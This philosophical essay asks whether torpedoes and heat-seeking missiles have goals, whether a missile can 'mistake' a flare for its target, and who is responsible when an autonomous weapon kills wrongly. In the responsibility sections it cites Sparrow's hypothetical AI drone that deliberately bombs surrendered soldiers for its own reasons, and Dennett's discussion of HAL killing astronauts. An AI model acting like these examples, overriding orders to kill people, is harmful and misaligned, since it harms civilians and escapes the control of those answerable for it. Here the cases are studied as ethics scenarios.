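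For example, suppose a torpedo must repeatedly choose between left and right, and it turns towards the ship nine times out of ten. A model that turns towards the ship with a probability of 0.9 predicts the torpedo's behaviour better than a coin toss would, so assuming the goal helps with prediction. But a torpedo that always turned away from the ship would be perfectly predictable, because zero is also an attainable success rate. Taken literally, the definition gives this torpedo the same score as one that always turns towards the ship. The score measures how much a goal helps us predict behaviour, so we still have to check whether the behaviour serves or frustrates that goal.

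*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. This is plausible if it means that the engineers' result depends on which hypotheses they compare and how likely they thought each was beforehand. But once they have made those choices, the torpedo's behaviour can still prove them wrong.

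*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because it uses behaviour both to define agency and as evidence for it. The paper recommends examining the underlying mechanisms, which would help with the torpedo. Suppose engineers added a circuit that switched the rudder connections whenever the error had grown three times in a row. The torpedo would then recover from the reversed steering, and the calculation would favour saying it had a goal, but anyone who opened it would find only a slightly more complex reflex.

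*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI systems, describes a test with a more practical aim, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test. It rates systems on several dimensions, including purpose, foresight and volition, and treats the levels as thresholds for managing risk. Chiappetta and Mahari based their definition of intentionality on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, so the word here is closer to intention than to aboutness, the property of being about something. To rate purpose, evaluators check whether a system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level is for purely reactive systems that do not represent a goal, and the highest is for systems that direct themselves across different contexts. A simple torpedo would be at the lowest level, however accurate it was.

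Dennett and Searle could watch the trial with the reversed steering, accept the engineers' starting assumptions, and agree that the probability of "reflex" was now 0.83. The engineers have measured how strongly the behaviour supports one description over another. To Searle, "goal" here would only mean behaving as if one had a goal, since neither hypothesis is about consciousness. He might still regard a reflex as evidence that the torpedo has no mind, since he suggested that physiologists look for "mechanical-like tropisms" in organisms that might lack consciousness. But if the torpedo had recovered, he would not have regarded the 0.94 for "goal" as evidence that it had a mind. A single recovery would not have satisfied Dennett either, because he requires a believer to be predictable in a great many ways. If the torpedo kept surprising its engineers by behaving rationally in new situations,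 Dennett would eventually say that it had beliefs, while Searle could still say that the metaphor had only become more useful.

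## Can a weapon mistake a decoy for its target?

A pilot sees a heat-seeking missile behind him and drops a flare that burns hotter than his engine. The missile turns towards the flare and explodes beside it. The pilot will probably say he fooled the missile, but it is hard to see how he could fool something unless it has beliefs, or at least states that can be false.

A missile that follows a flare instead of an aircraft has failed its users, who wanted to bring down the aircraft. It has also worked exactly as built, if its engineers designed it to steer towards the strongest source of heat. Both descriptions can be true, and neither implies that anything in the missile represents aircraft. Similarly, an umbrella can be too small for two people without having a false belief about them. But if we say that the missile mistook the flare for an aircraft, we imply that some state inside it meant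 "aircraft".

Many philosophers think nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Suppose a woman mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. She is in a state whose content is "cat", and she wrongly applies it to the paper. The missile also has an internal state, which we can call L for "locked on", and this time the flare caused it. L was correct if it means "heat source" but false if it means "aircraft". If nothing could make L false, we would have little reason to say that it meant anything.

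### When every cause is correct

The simplest theory of content, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever causes it. Aircraft cause the missile's state L, so L means "aircraft". But flares cause L too, so L must mean "flare or aircraft", which makes L true when the missile followed the flare. If the sun or a burning oil well ever triggers L, then L means that too. Error is therefore impossible, because anything that causes L is included in its meaning. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

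The theory also fails in cases that involve no error. If a friend's talk about his dog makes a man think of his own cat, the talk caused the thought, but the thought is not about the talk. Likewise, a technician can trigger L by testing the missile with a lamp, but it would be odd to conclude that L is partly about lamps. *Covariance II* mentions the opposite difficulty, that not all cats cause the symbol for cats. Similarly, an aircraft gliding with its engine off may not cause L.

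Counting only the causes that operate in favourable conditions would not settle what L means, because we call conditions favourable on the assumption that L should mean "aircraft". Only aircraft would cause L on a test range without flares, fires or sunshine, but if we chose a range where flares fell and no aircraft flew, L would mean "flare".

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. On this view, crumpled paper causes thoughts of cats only because cats do. If cats stopped causing such thoughts, the paper would stop too, but cats could still cause them if the paper stopped. A flare's triggering of L does not depend on aircraft in this way. If all aircraft engines became too cool to trigger L, flares would still trigger it, because they are hot. Fodor's solution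 therefore seems to give L the content "heat source", in which case the missile made no mistake.

### What the state is for

The American philosopher Fred Dretske allowed for error by distinguishing what a signal indicates from what it is supposed to indicate. In his strict sense, L indicates an aircraft only if, in the prevailing conditions, the probability of an aircraft given L is 1. A ringing doorbell, one of his examples, indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it. If squirrels start ringing doorbells, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor, though it is still supposed to. Similarly, L might indicate an aircraft until pilots start carrying flares. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can therefore misrepresent, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

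An instrument gets this function from people. A fuel gauge that shows "full" when the tank is empty is wrong because people use it to show how much fuel there is. Dretske called such functions assigned, and regarded any meaning based on them as derived intentionality, borrowed from the people who assign them. L can be false in this derived sense if engineers use it to stand for an aircraft, but Dretske was looking for functions that do not depend on anyone's purposes.

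Dretske considered ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment containing little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upwards and die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Dretske was not satisfied that this is a mistake in nature, though it looks like one. The magnets may have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, or just the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. We can ask the same about L, which may have the function of indicating aircraft or just heat. A second sensor would not settle the matter. If the missile also detected engine noise, L might have the function of indicating "heat or noise".

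Dretske answered that a creature with definite representations must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so no fixed list of signals would cover everything its state indicates. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, but he still required it for the content to explain behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system comes to cause pecking partly because that state goes with red pellets. The simple missile has learned nothing, and its engineers' knowledge that L goes with heat explains why L is connected to the fins.

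### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a lead pellet that an experimenter tosses to it. In "Biosemantics" (1989), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan explained what an internal state means by what its users, or "consumers", need from it rather than by what causes it. Here the consumer is the frog's prey-catching system. Such systems persisted because they fed frogs, and they did so only when there was food where the frog snapped. The state therefore means that there is frog food there, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. A state does not have to be reliable to have a meaning. A beaver's tail splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as diving for cover had saved enough beavers.

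In the missile, the steering system is the consumer of L. If steering towards the source of L serves its purpose only when the source is an aircraft, then L means "aircraft", and the missile misrepresented the flare as an aircraft.

Karen Neander drew a different conclusion about the frog. Its eyes and brain cannot detect whether a thing is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for responding to nutrition. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, and Neander takes that to be the content. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no visual error, though a frog with brain damage that tries to catch its own limb does. By the same reasoning, L means "heat source", and a missile would misrepresent only in cases such as a damaged detector sending it after a cold cloud. On her account, L would not merely mean "radiation on the sensor", because the missile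 responds to the radiation as a means of responding to the hot object, and not the other way round.

They disagree because a trait usually persists for a chain of reasons. Engineers might keep a detector because it responds to heat, and so leads missiles to aircraft, brings down enemy aircraft, and persuades governments to order more missiles. Knowing the detector's function does not settle which link in this chain is the content of L. Neander stops at the first link, and Millikan's reasoning goes further. But Hall objected that it is then hard to stop. An infected fly does a frog no good, so perhaps the frog's state means "food without an infection". An air force gains little by shooting down an aircraft that was about to crash anyway, but it would be strange if L meant "aircraft that is not about to crash".

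Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan is even closer to the case of the flare. He imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to see it. The ability to see red spreads among them only because the climb keeps them away from predators in the valley. Millikan accepts that when a kimu sees red, its state therefore represents fewer predators in that direction. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk over to it. A missile that flies to a flare instead of the cold aircraft beside it seems to seek heat just as the kimu seek red.

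*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* still lists this problem among the important objections that nobody has satisfactorily answered. A participant in the discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* goes further, arguing that no theory of this type can distinguish representing cows from representing undetached cow parts. A gunner can ignore that difficulty, because hitting an aircraft's undetached parts means hitting the aircraft. But the difference between "aircraft" and "heat source" matters to him, because a flare is a heat source and not an aircraft.

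Even if Millikan is right about the frog, a missile's design alone would not give it original intentionality under her theory. Selection can explain original intentionality only if it involves nobody's intentions, as in natural selection. Engineers choose between prototypes intentionally, so if L means "aircraft" because they kept the circuits that found aircraft, its meaning still derives from them.

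### The vending machine in Panama

In 1987 Dennett gave an example of how much the meaning of such a state can depend on people. A vending machine built in the United States enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, we say that the machine has made an error. The same machine could be used in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as an American quarter. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, accepting a quarter-balboa there is correct and accepting an American quarter is an error.

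Dennett asked what the machine's state means when it accepts its first Panamanian coin. If a local soft-drink company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one it accepts. If someone sent it to Panama by accident, the state means nothing until somebody decides to use the machine. This would be true even if a counter inside the machine had recorded over a million American quarters.

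Suppose a fire service buys surplus heat-seekers and fits them to drones that drop water on burning scrubland. L now works properly when it leads a drone to a fire. The fire service wants to find a flare burning on dry grass and ignore the engine of a passing aircraft, so the target and the decoy have switched, even though the circuit and its state are the same.

When Dennett raised the vending machine in a discussion of misrepresentation, Fodor called it irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett agreed that the machine's errors depend on its users, but he thought that people's errors depend on natural selection in much the same way. He held that if two interpretations of a state are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. Fodor thought there was such a fact about people, but neither of them thought there was one about vending machines,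 so their dispute does not affect the case of a simple missile. Whether its pursuit of the flare was an error depends on what people chose it to find.

### "Enemy" is not a temperature

The missile's users wanted to hit an enemy aircraft specifically, and "enemy aircraft" is the hardest of the three contents to ascribe to L.

| Theory | What L means | Did L misrepresent the flare? | Could L mean "enemy aircraft"? |
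|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | whatever triggers it | no | no, because friendly aircraft trigger it too |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependency | heat source | no | no, because heat triggers it whoever owns the aircraft |
| Dretske's assigned functions | what people use it to indicate | yes, if they use it to indicate aircraft | only if people use it to indicate enemies |
| Neander's response functions | heat source | no | no, because the missile cannot respond to allegiance |
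| Millikan's consumers | aircraft, on the simplest account | yes | perhaps, because hitting a friendly aircraft does not help the users |

Suppose two countries fly the same type of aircraft and sign a ceasefire that takes effect at noon. An aircraft that was an enemy at 11.59 is no longer one at 12.01, although its engine heat, outline and radar echo have not changed. Enemies, like the crumpled shirts in Fodor's argument about paramecia, do not appear in any law of nature. An aircraft is an enemy because of what governments and commanders have decided.

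One might object that a sensor can indicate something that depends on human decisions. A coin is legal tender only because of a law, yet a vending machine detects quarters well enough by their size and metal. For Dretske, indication requires only a connection that is not coincidental, not a law of nature. If only the enemy flies twin-engined aircraft in a certain area, a sensor that counts engines can indicate enemies there. The same is true of a radio device that queries an approaching aircraft for a secret code. But these sensors detect engines and codes, and they indicate enemies only as long as people keep to certain arrangements about who flies which aircraft and who has the code. An airliner whose crew has never heard of the code will not answer either. If the arrangements change, the sensor's readings can stay the same even though different aircraft are now enemies.

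A human gunner cannot see allegiance either. He knows who the enemy is because someone told him, and if he hears about the ceasefire, he can look at the same aircraft and hold his fire. Engineers could store a list of enemy aircraft in a missile and add a radio link to update it. Some state of the missile might then stand for "enemy", but only because people wrote the list.

*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that a screwdriver used to drive a particular screw inherits the function of driving that screw into that piece of wood from its user's intention. A missile fired at a particular bomber would similarly inherit the function of hitting that bomber, and it would fail in this function if it followed the flare. But suppose the crew mistake an airliner for a bomber and fire at it. If the missile hits the airliner, it has hit the aircraft they aimed at. The crew held the false belief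 about whose aircraft it was, and who is to blame for the misidentification is a separate question.

The missile's history does not give it the concept of an enemy either. Engineers usually develop a missile by firing it at their own side's drones and keeping the designs that hit, so no hit in those trials depends on the target being an enemy. Only the people running the trials think of the drones as stand-ins for enemy aircraft.

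### Does training make the error the missile's own?

Engineers could train a missile instead of wiring it to follow heat. Dretske thought that learning could make an important difference. He told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was new, but could acquire it through its own experience. But he later argued, in 1993, that intelligence cannot be artificial because it has to be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske knew about computer systems that learn.

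In supervised learning, engineers train a program on many examples labelled with the correct answers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training procedure compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts its connections to make that label more likely. An internal pattern might come to appear in response to pictures of pandas and cause the output "panda", and training would preserve the pattern because it does this. This satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency, but Butlin does not think AlexNet is an agent, because it has learned only to give the right answer to each picture, and its answers do not affect which picture it gets next.

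In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It may have to accept no reward now for a larger one later. Suppose a missile in a simulator can swing wide to get a clearer view of a hot object. The program estimates that this is worth 2. Swinging wide earns no reward in itself, but the best action available afterwards has an estimated value of 10. One common method multiplies the later value by a discount factor, say 0.9, and compares the result with the present estimate:

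0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

Because the difference is positive, the program raises its estimate for swinging wide. It can come to choose an action because of what the action makes possible later. Butlin says that systems with this kind of history are agents and have goals, whereas parts of a classifier have only functions. He adds that a system keeps its goals if engineers stop its learning after training, as they might before putting a missile into service, but that a second system trained by supervised learning to copy all its behaviour would not have those goals.

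Butlin holds that training can create standards of success and failure, though he does not offer a theory of representation. By such a standard, a trained classifier makes an error when it labels a flare "aircraft", whereas a missile wired to follow heat makes no error by the standard of its own circuit when it follows a flare. But the people who labelled the pictures set the classifier's standard. If they labelled some of the aircraft "enemy", the network could learn which shapes and markings went with that label, and would keep applying it after a ceasefire. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the correct action, but somebody still decides which hits in a simulator earn a reward.

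Training does not remove the old uncertainty about content either. Suppose engineers find a pattern in the network that occurs whenever an aircraft is in view. If every aircraft in the training pictures trailed exhaust and no flare did, the pattern may be a response to exhaust, which training would also have preserved. If the pattern means whatever causes it, as a crude causal theory holds, its meaning includes any new flare that triggers it. To say that the pattern means "aircraft", the engineers need some reason to count the flare as a wrong cause. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about research into the inner workings of trained networks, criticizes most of this research for not dealing with misrepresentation.

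Theories based on history also have an odd consequence. If a storm in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of the trained missile, the copy would follow the same flares, but with no history of training or design, it would have no standard by which it could be wrong. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* argues that theories based on the past also have trouble giving a state a definite content while leaving room for error, and proposes looking forward instead. On that approach, we might ask what the missile does after it turns towards the flare. The simple missile carries on until it explodes. Another might predict that an aircraft will keep its speed, detect that the flare is slowing down and falling, and go back to searching. The second missile's later states would count against its earlier one, which is at least closer to what happens when a person discovers a mistake.

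### Malfunction, design limit or mistake

Engineers can investigate why a missile followed a flare without an agreed theory of content. They can fly a drone that drops the same kind of flare and fire twenty missiles of the same type at it. If nineteen hit the drone and one follows the flare, they should suspect a malfunction, because that missile behaved differently from others of its type. They can then look for a cracked detector or a loose wire.

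If all twenty follow the flare, the fault is a limit of the design. Nothing is broken, so repairs and stricter inspections would not help. The remaining options are to redesign the missile or to warn crews not to rely on it against aircraft that carry flares. Dennett remarks that the owners of vending machines often tolerate such limits, because no detector is foolproof and a better one can cost more than the bad coins do.

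Now suppose the missiles carry a trained classifier, which rejects the flare in seventeen of the twenty trials. The three failures all occur when the flare is in front of the sun, and the classifier rejects it from any other angle. Saying that the missile made a mistake is useful here, because it has a way of telling flares from aircraft, which gave the wrong result in those three trials. The engineers could add training pictures taken against the sun, or make the missile take another image from a different angle before selecting a target.

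But if the missile correctly classifies and hits an aircraft that turns out to be friendly, the engineers could run the same trials for years without finding the error, because the detector worked and the classification was true. To find out what went wrong, someone would have to ask what the crew believed about the aircraft when they fired, or who had last updated the list of enemies.

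## Who is responsible when an automated weapon kills wrongly?

Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon over a valley for six hours to attack enemy troop carriers. The weapon is a small unmanned aircraft that compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description of a troop carrier's size, outline and engine heat. The commander has kept to the law, and he has reports that only enemy troops use the road. In the fourth hour the weapon destroys a vehicle that matches the profile. The vehicle is an ambulance, which the enemy built on the same chassis as its troop carriers. The attack kills two medics and three patients.

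Nothing in the weapon was broken, and any other weapon of the same type would have struck the ambulance too. The programmers had never heard of the valley, and the commander never saw the ambulance. Few of us would think of blaming the weapon, even though, if it "chose" its target, it might seem to be the only one that made any decision about these five people.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a more dramatic case. An unmanned aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error and has reasons for what it does, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners or to frighten other soldiers. He asked whom we should try for this war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

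1. It is wrong to use a weapon if we typically could not justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, we could not justly hold its programmers responsible for those deaths.
3. We could not justly hold the commanding officer responsible either.
4. Nor could we hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else whom we could hold responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

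Sparrow supports the first premise by arguing that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and that armies would behave much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

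He gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers take on the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

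The commander is harder to excuse. An artillery officer is responsible if his shells land off target, because he accepted that risk when he fired. Sparrow concedes that the same may be true of a commander who uses an autonomous weapon, if autonomy only means that the weapon is unpredictable. But he thinks autonomy must mean more than that, since people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than shells. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and its orders influence the choice without determining it. He concludes that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for what the weapon chose.

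Sparrow argues that docking the machine's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks would not punish it unless it suffered. Its suffering would have to matter so much to us that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would be morally no better than sending the soldier. He expects automated weapons to remain somewhere between tools and persons for the foreseeable future. He compares them to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for those decisions.

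The weapon in the valley is probably not in this middle region. It selects its target only by comparing measurements with a fixed profile, and it does not learn or have reasons. Sparrow himself says that weapons which merely pursue a target without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. His argument would apply to the ambulance only if the weapon were much more sophisticated.

### Choice and control

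Three years earlier, Matthias had reached a similar conclusion in *The responsibility gap* by considering how machines learn. Traditionally, we hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what the machine does. But neural networks and other learning systems change their behaviour in use, so the people who make and operate them cannot, even in principle, predict what they will do. He inferred that we cannot hold these people responsible. He thought that society would have to accept this gap because giving up such machines was not a realistic option, whereas Sparrow thinks that we should give up the weapons.

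These arguments suggest two ways a responsibility gap could arise. The argument from choice is that the weapon's own decision comes between the commander and the deaths, much as a grown man's decision to rob a bank comes between his parents and the robbery. This requires the weapon to be an agent of some kind. The argument from lack of control is that no person could have foreseen or controlled what happened. This argument applies whether or not the weapon has a mind, because people cannot foresee or control some landslides either.

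Sparrow uses both arguments. We can separate them by rewording his reasons without intentional language, as Chisholm did with the claim that a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12.

| Whom Sparrow excuses | His reason | The reason reworded | Does it still excuse them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | the weapon makes choices they did not predict | the weapon's settings change in use, with effects they did not predict | perhaps, but the comparison with parents no longer helps |
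| Commander | the weapon chooses its own targets | the weapon strikes whatever matches its profile | no, because he is now like the artillery officer |
| Machine | it cannot suffer | no rewording needed | yes, and all the more clearly if it has no mental states |

The argument from choice therefore has conflicting requirements. The weapon must be enough like a person for its decision to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not so much like a person that it bears the responsibility itself.

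In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow considers the objection that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He acknowledges that the strongest form of this objection depends on regarding the robot itself as the killer. If people use the robot to kill, whether this is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He still thinks the objection is strong enough to justify a ban.

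### Is there anything between a tool and an agent?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, summarises the argument of his article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which says that Sparrow and others incoherently assume a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He argues that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not, with no middle region between the two. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we may also wrong it by reprogramming it or sending it to war. If it is not, the people who contributed to the harm are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have known, the deaths were an accident, like those from any unforeseeable equipment failure.

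Robillard also compares an autonomous weapon to an institution. He thinks that replacing the software with an office of clerks who apply the same rules would make no moral difference. In the valley, the clerks would compare each vehicle's measurements with the profile and pass on the result. If they approved the strike on the ambulance, investigators would ask who had written the rules and whether anyone had checked them against the enemy's ambulances.

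This argument is convincing for a fixed profile. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly treats such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions their programmers made. But a ten-year-old can make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them, so the combination Robillard finds incoherent exists. He could reply that a child is not an agent in the morally relevant sense. His two alternatives would then cover every case, but he would still have to show that the choices of something like a child never relieve the adults of responsibility.

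Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that a responsibility gap can arise when children kill. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But there is no such gap for killings by the children whom Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted in central Africa. Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for those killings because they armed the children and led them into actions where unjust killings were likely.

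Kony wanted unjust killings, but Simpson and Müller argue that the point does not depend on this. It is negligent to let a learner drive alone, even if he can nearly drive. Likewise, an army that gives a lethal task to a nearly competent machine is responsible for what goes wrong. On this view, the weapon could make genuine choices in the valley without relieving anyone of responsibility. The important questions are whether it was competent to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier and, if not, who knew.

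### Taking a risk with somebody's life

The argument from lack of control does not depend on the weapon choosing anything, so these replies do not answer it. But unpredictability alone does not excuse people. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) describes a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm. If someone knows that he can neither predict nor control it, and uses it anyway, we can sensibly hold him responsible for the harm. Matthias's premise that nobody can predict a learning machine's behaviour could therefore be a reason to blame the person who released it.

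Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, explains this by asking exactly what a commander controls. He gives a demanding definition that has two parts. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if he gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander in the valley does not control whether the weapon strikes this ambulance. If the ambulance had set off ten minutes later, the weapon might have hit a different vehicle or found nothing. But he does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome, that the weapon patrols the valley and hits either some vehicle or none. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who uses a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse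 him for that.

Unlike the killer, our commander does not mean to kill someone who should not die. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who orders rangers to attempt a dangerous rescue. The attempt fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader hoped they would survive, but he still has to answer for the decision to take the risk. Being answerable means owing people an explanation and perhaps an apology. Whether he is also to blame depends partly on the available evidence and whether he was reckless or negligent.

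One could object that the commander's "wider outcome" is little more than the launch itself, which nobody doubted he controlled. Sparrow could grant that the commander must answer for the launch and still say that nobody is responsible for the deaths of these five people. Himmelreich accepts something close to this, since he holds the commander responsible for imposing the risk but not for the particular bombing. But the families could then learn who imposed the risk and why, which is much of what Sparrow said they were entitled to know.

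Control is only one condition of responsibility. Himmelreich treats what the commander knew as a separate question, and it may matter more. A commander who had read that the enemy used armoured ambulances, and launched the weapon without checking for them, would be negligent. If he had looked for such reports and found none, he would still owe the families an explanation, but he would be much harder to blame.

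### How much risk is acceptable?

Every weapon sometimes kills the wrong people, so we need some standard for deciding when the risk was too great. Simpson and Müller take theirs from engineering, where a system's tolerance level is the degree of reliability it ought to have. If a bridge collapses, the driver is responsible if he took a 7-tonne lorry across it despite a 5-tonne limit, and the engineer is responsible if she put too much sand in the concrete. But nobody is to blame if the cause was a flood that comes only once in 300 years and building for it would have wasted resources.

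By the same reasoning, a weapon could wrongly kill someone without anyone being to blame, because the weapon was as reliable as morality requires. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap. It arises for lifts and medicines as well as weapons, and doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind.

Applying this to weapons is more controversial, because civilians in the valley never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the attacker's safety. The philosopher James Lenman compared two policies for a population of 20 million to show why it matters how a risk is distributed. Simpson and Müller add a policy they consider closer to the use of autonomous weapons.

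| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Lenman's equal policy | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Lenman's unequal policy | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Simpson and Müller's addition | none for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

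Lenman's unequal policy saves more lives than his equal one, but it multiplies the risk to a million people by five for the benefit of everyone else. The added policy is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than if we did nothing. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the added policy, because the attacker's soldiers escape the risk of combat entirely and enemy civilians are safer than they would be if human soldiers fought. They therefore require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

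The ambulance case shows a problem with treating civilians as one group. Suppose the weapon halves the average risk to civilians in the valley but strikes every armoured ambulance it detects, whereas human pilots would notice the red cross on the roof half the time. Ambulance crews are then like the million people whose risk increases under Lenman's unequal policy. Simpson and Müller accept that we must be able to justify a risk to each person who bears it, so by their own standard a lower average risk is not enough. They also give armoured vehicles as a promising target for such weapons because of their distinctive heat and shape, but the weapon in the valley hits the ambulance for the same reason.

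The comparison with human soldiers also assumes that the soldiers would have attacked. If the weapon halves the risk to civilians in each attack, but the army attacks three times as often because it has no pilots to lose, the total risk rises by half. Simpson and Müller mention the related worry that such weapons could make going to war too easy, but do not claim to have settled it. They conclude that governments should regulate and test the weapons instead of banning them. Their proposal also casts doubt on Sparrow's fifth premise, because we could hold officials responsible too if they approved a weapon without adequate testing.

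### Supervision after the launch

Nyholm grants that military robots are agents of a kind, but distinguishes several grades of agency. A robot that moves around a room collecting objects of a certain shape has basic agency. A more advanced agent also follows rules about how to pursue its goal, and may be supervised by an authority that can stop it. He thinks current military robots are at most supervised agents of this kind. Officers set the robots' goals, and engineers modify the robots if the officers are dissatisfied.

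Nyholm therefore describes the robot and the people as collaborators with unequal responsibility. If an adult plans a bank robbery, directs it, and has a child hold the gun, we hold the adult responsible although the child does most of the work. Nyholm would similarly look for responsibility among the people who supervise the weapon, can stop it, set how it operates, or understand roughly how it works. He allows that there could be a responsibility gap if a military robot magically appeared on the battlefield and joined the fighting. The torpedo that a storm assembled in a scrapyard would be such a case, but an army knows where its own weapons came from.

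Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, objects that these machines probably lack the abilities needed for collaboration. He suggests treating responsibility for what they do as responsibility for using an instrument. This seems to describe the weapon in the valley better, since it doesn't understand that it is taking part in anything. The commander would have to answer for the strike whether the weapon was his instrument or his junior collaborator.

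Supervision may have done little to protect the people in the ambulance. If nobody was watching when the weapon found it, the power to withdraw or reprogram the weapon could only prevent another mistake. Sparrow expected supervision to decline, because enemies can jam communications and some fighting will become too fast for people. Even an officer who had to approve every strike might have seen only an icon marked "troop carrier" and relied on the same mistaken identification. An army that knows its supervision is ineffective has another reason to be careful about where it sends the weapon.

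Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap by having a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. A general could promise to explain each strike, resign if one went badly wrong, or have his government pay compensation. It is less clear that he could make himself blameworthy by agreement, since a mother who offers to take the blame for her son's crime does not become guilty of it.

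### Finding out who knew

In a large organisation, the relevant knowledge may be spread among so many people that nobody can work out who was at fault. A reader commenting on Robillard's post argued that even if Robillard is right in principle, a practical gap could remain, because many people may be involved between a learning weapon's design and its use. In the valley, an engineer might have known which vehicles share the chassis, and an intelligence analyst might have known that one of them was an ambulance, without either knowing what the other knew.

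*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US government institute for security studies in Honolulu, is more optimistic. It points out that human decisions in battle have always been opaque, because fear, memory and time pressure affect them. An AI system can store a detailed record of the information it processed and the options it did not select, and an inquiry could use this record as evidence against a commander. On this view, the ethical problem is that machines may behave too unpredictably, not that they lack responsibility.

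A good record would help the inquiry. It might show, for example, that the vehicle's outline closely matched the profile, that the weapon never checked for the red cross, and that a particular officer approved the profile in March. But it would not show whether that officer should have known about the ambulances. Records can identify a responsible person whom nobody could otherwise find. If everyone took reasonable care, records can't make anyone responsible, though they may be the best evidence of that care.

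### What a machine would need to be blameworthy

Dennett's "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?" (1997) considers whether a machine itself could be to blame for killing. Its main example is HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. By Dennett's standards, a chess computer such as Deep Blue already has beliefs and desires about the game. But he thought moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. A person with this ability can wish they did not want revenge, or realise that someone has misunderstood them. Dennett saw little sign of this ability in Deep Blue, but the film portrays HAL as having it.

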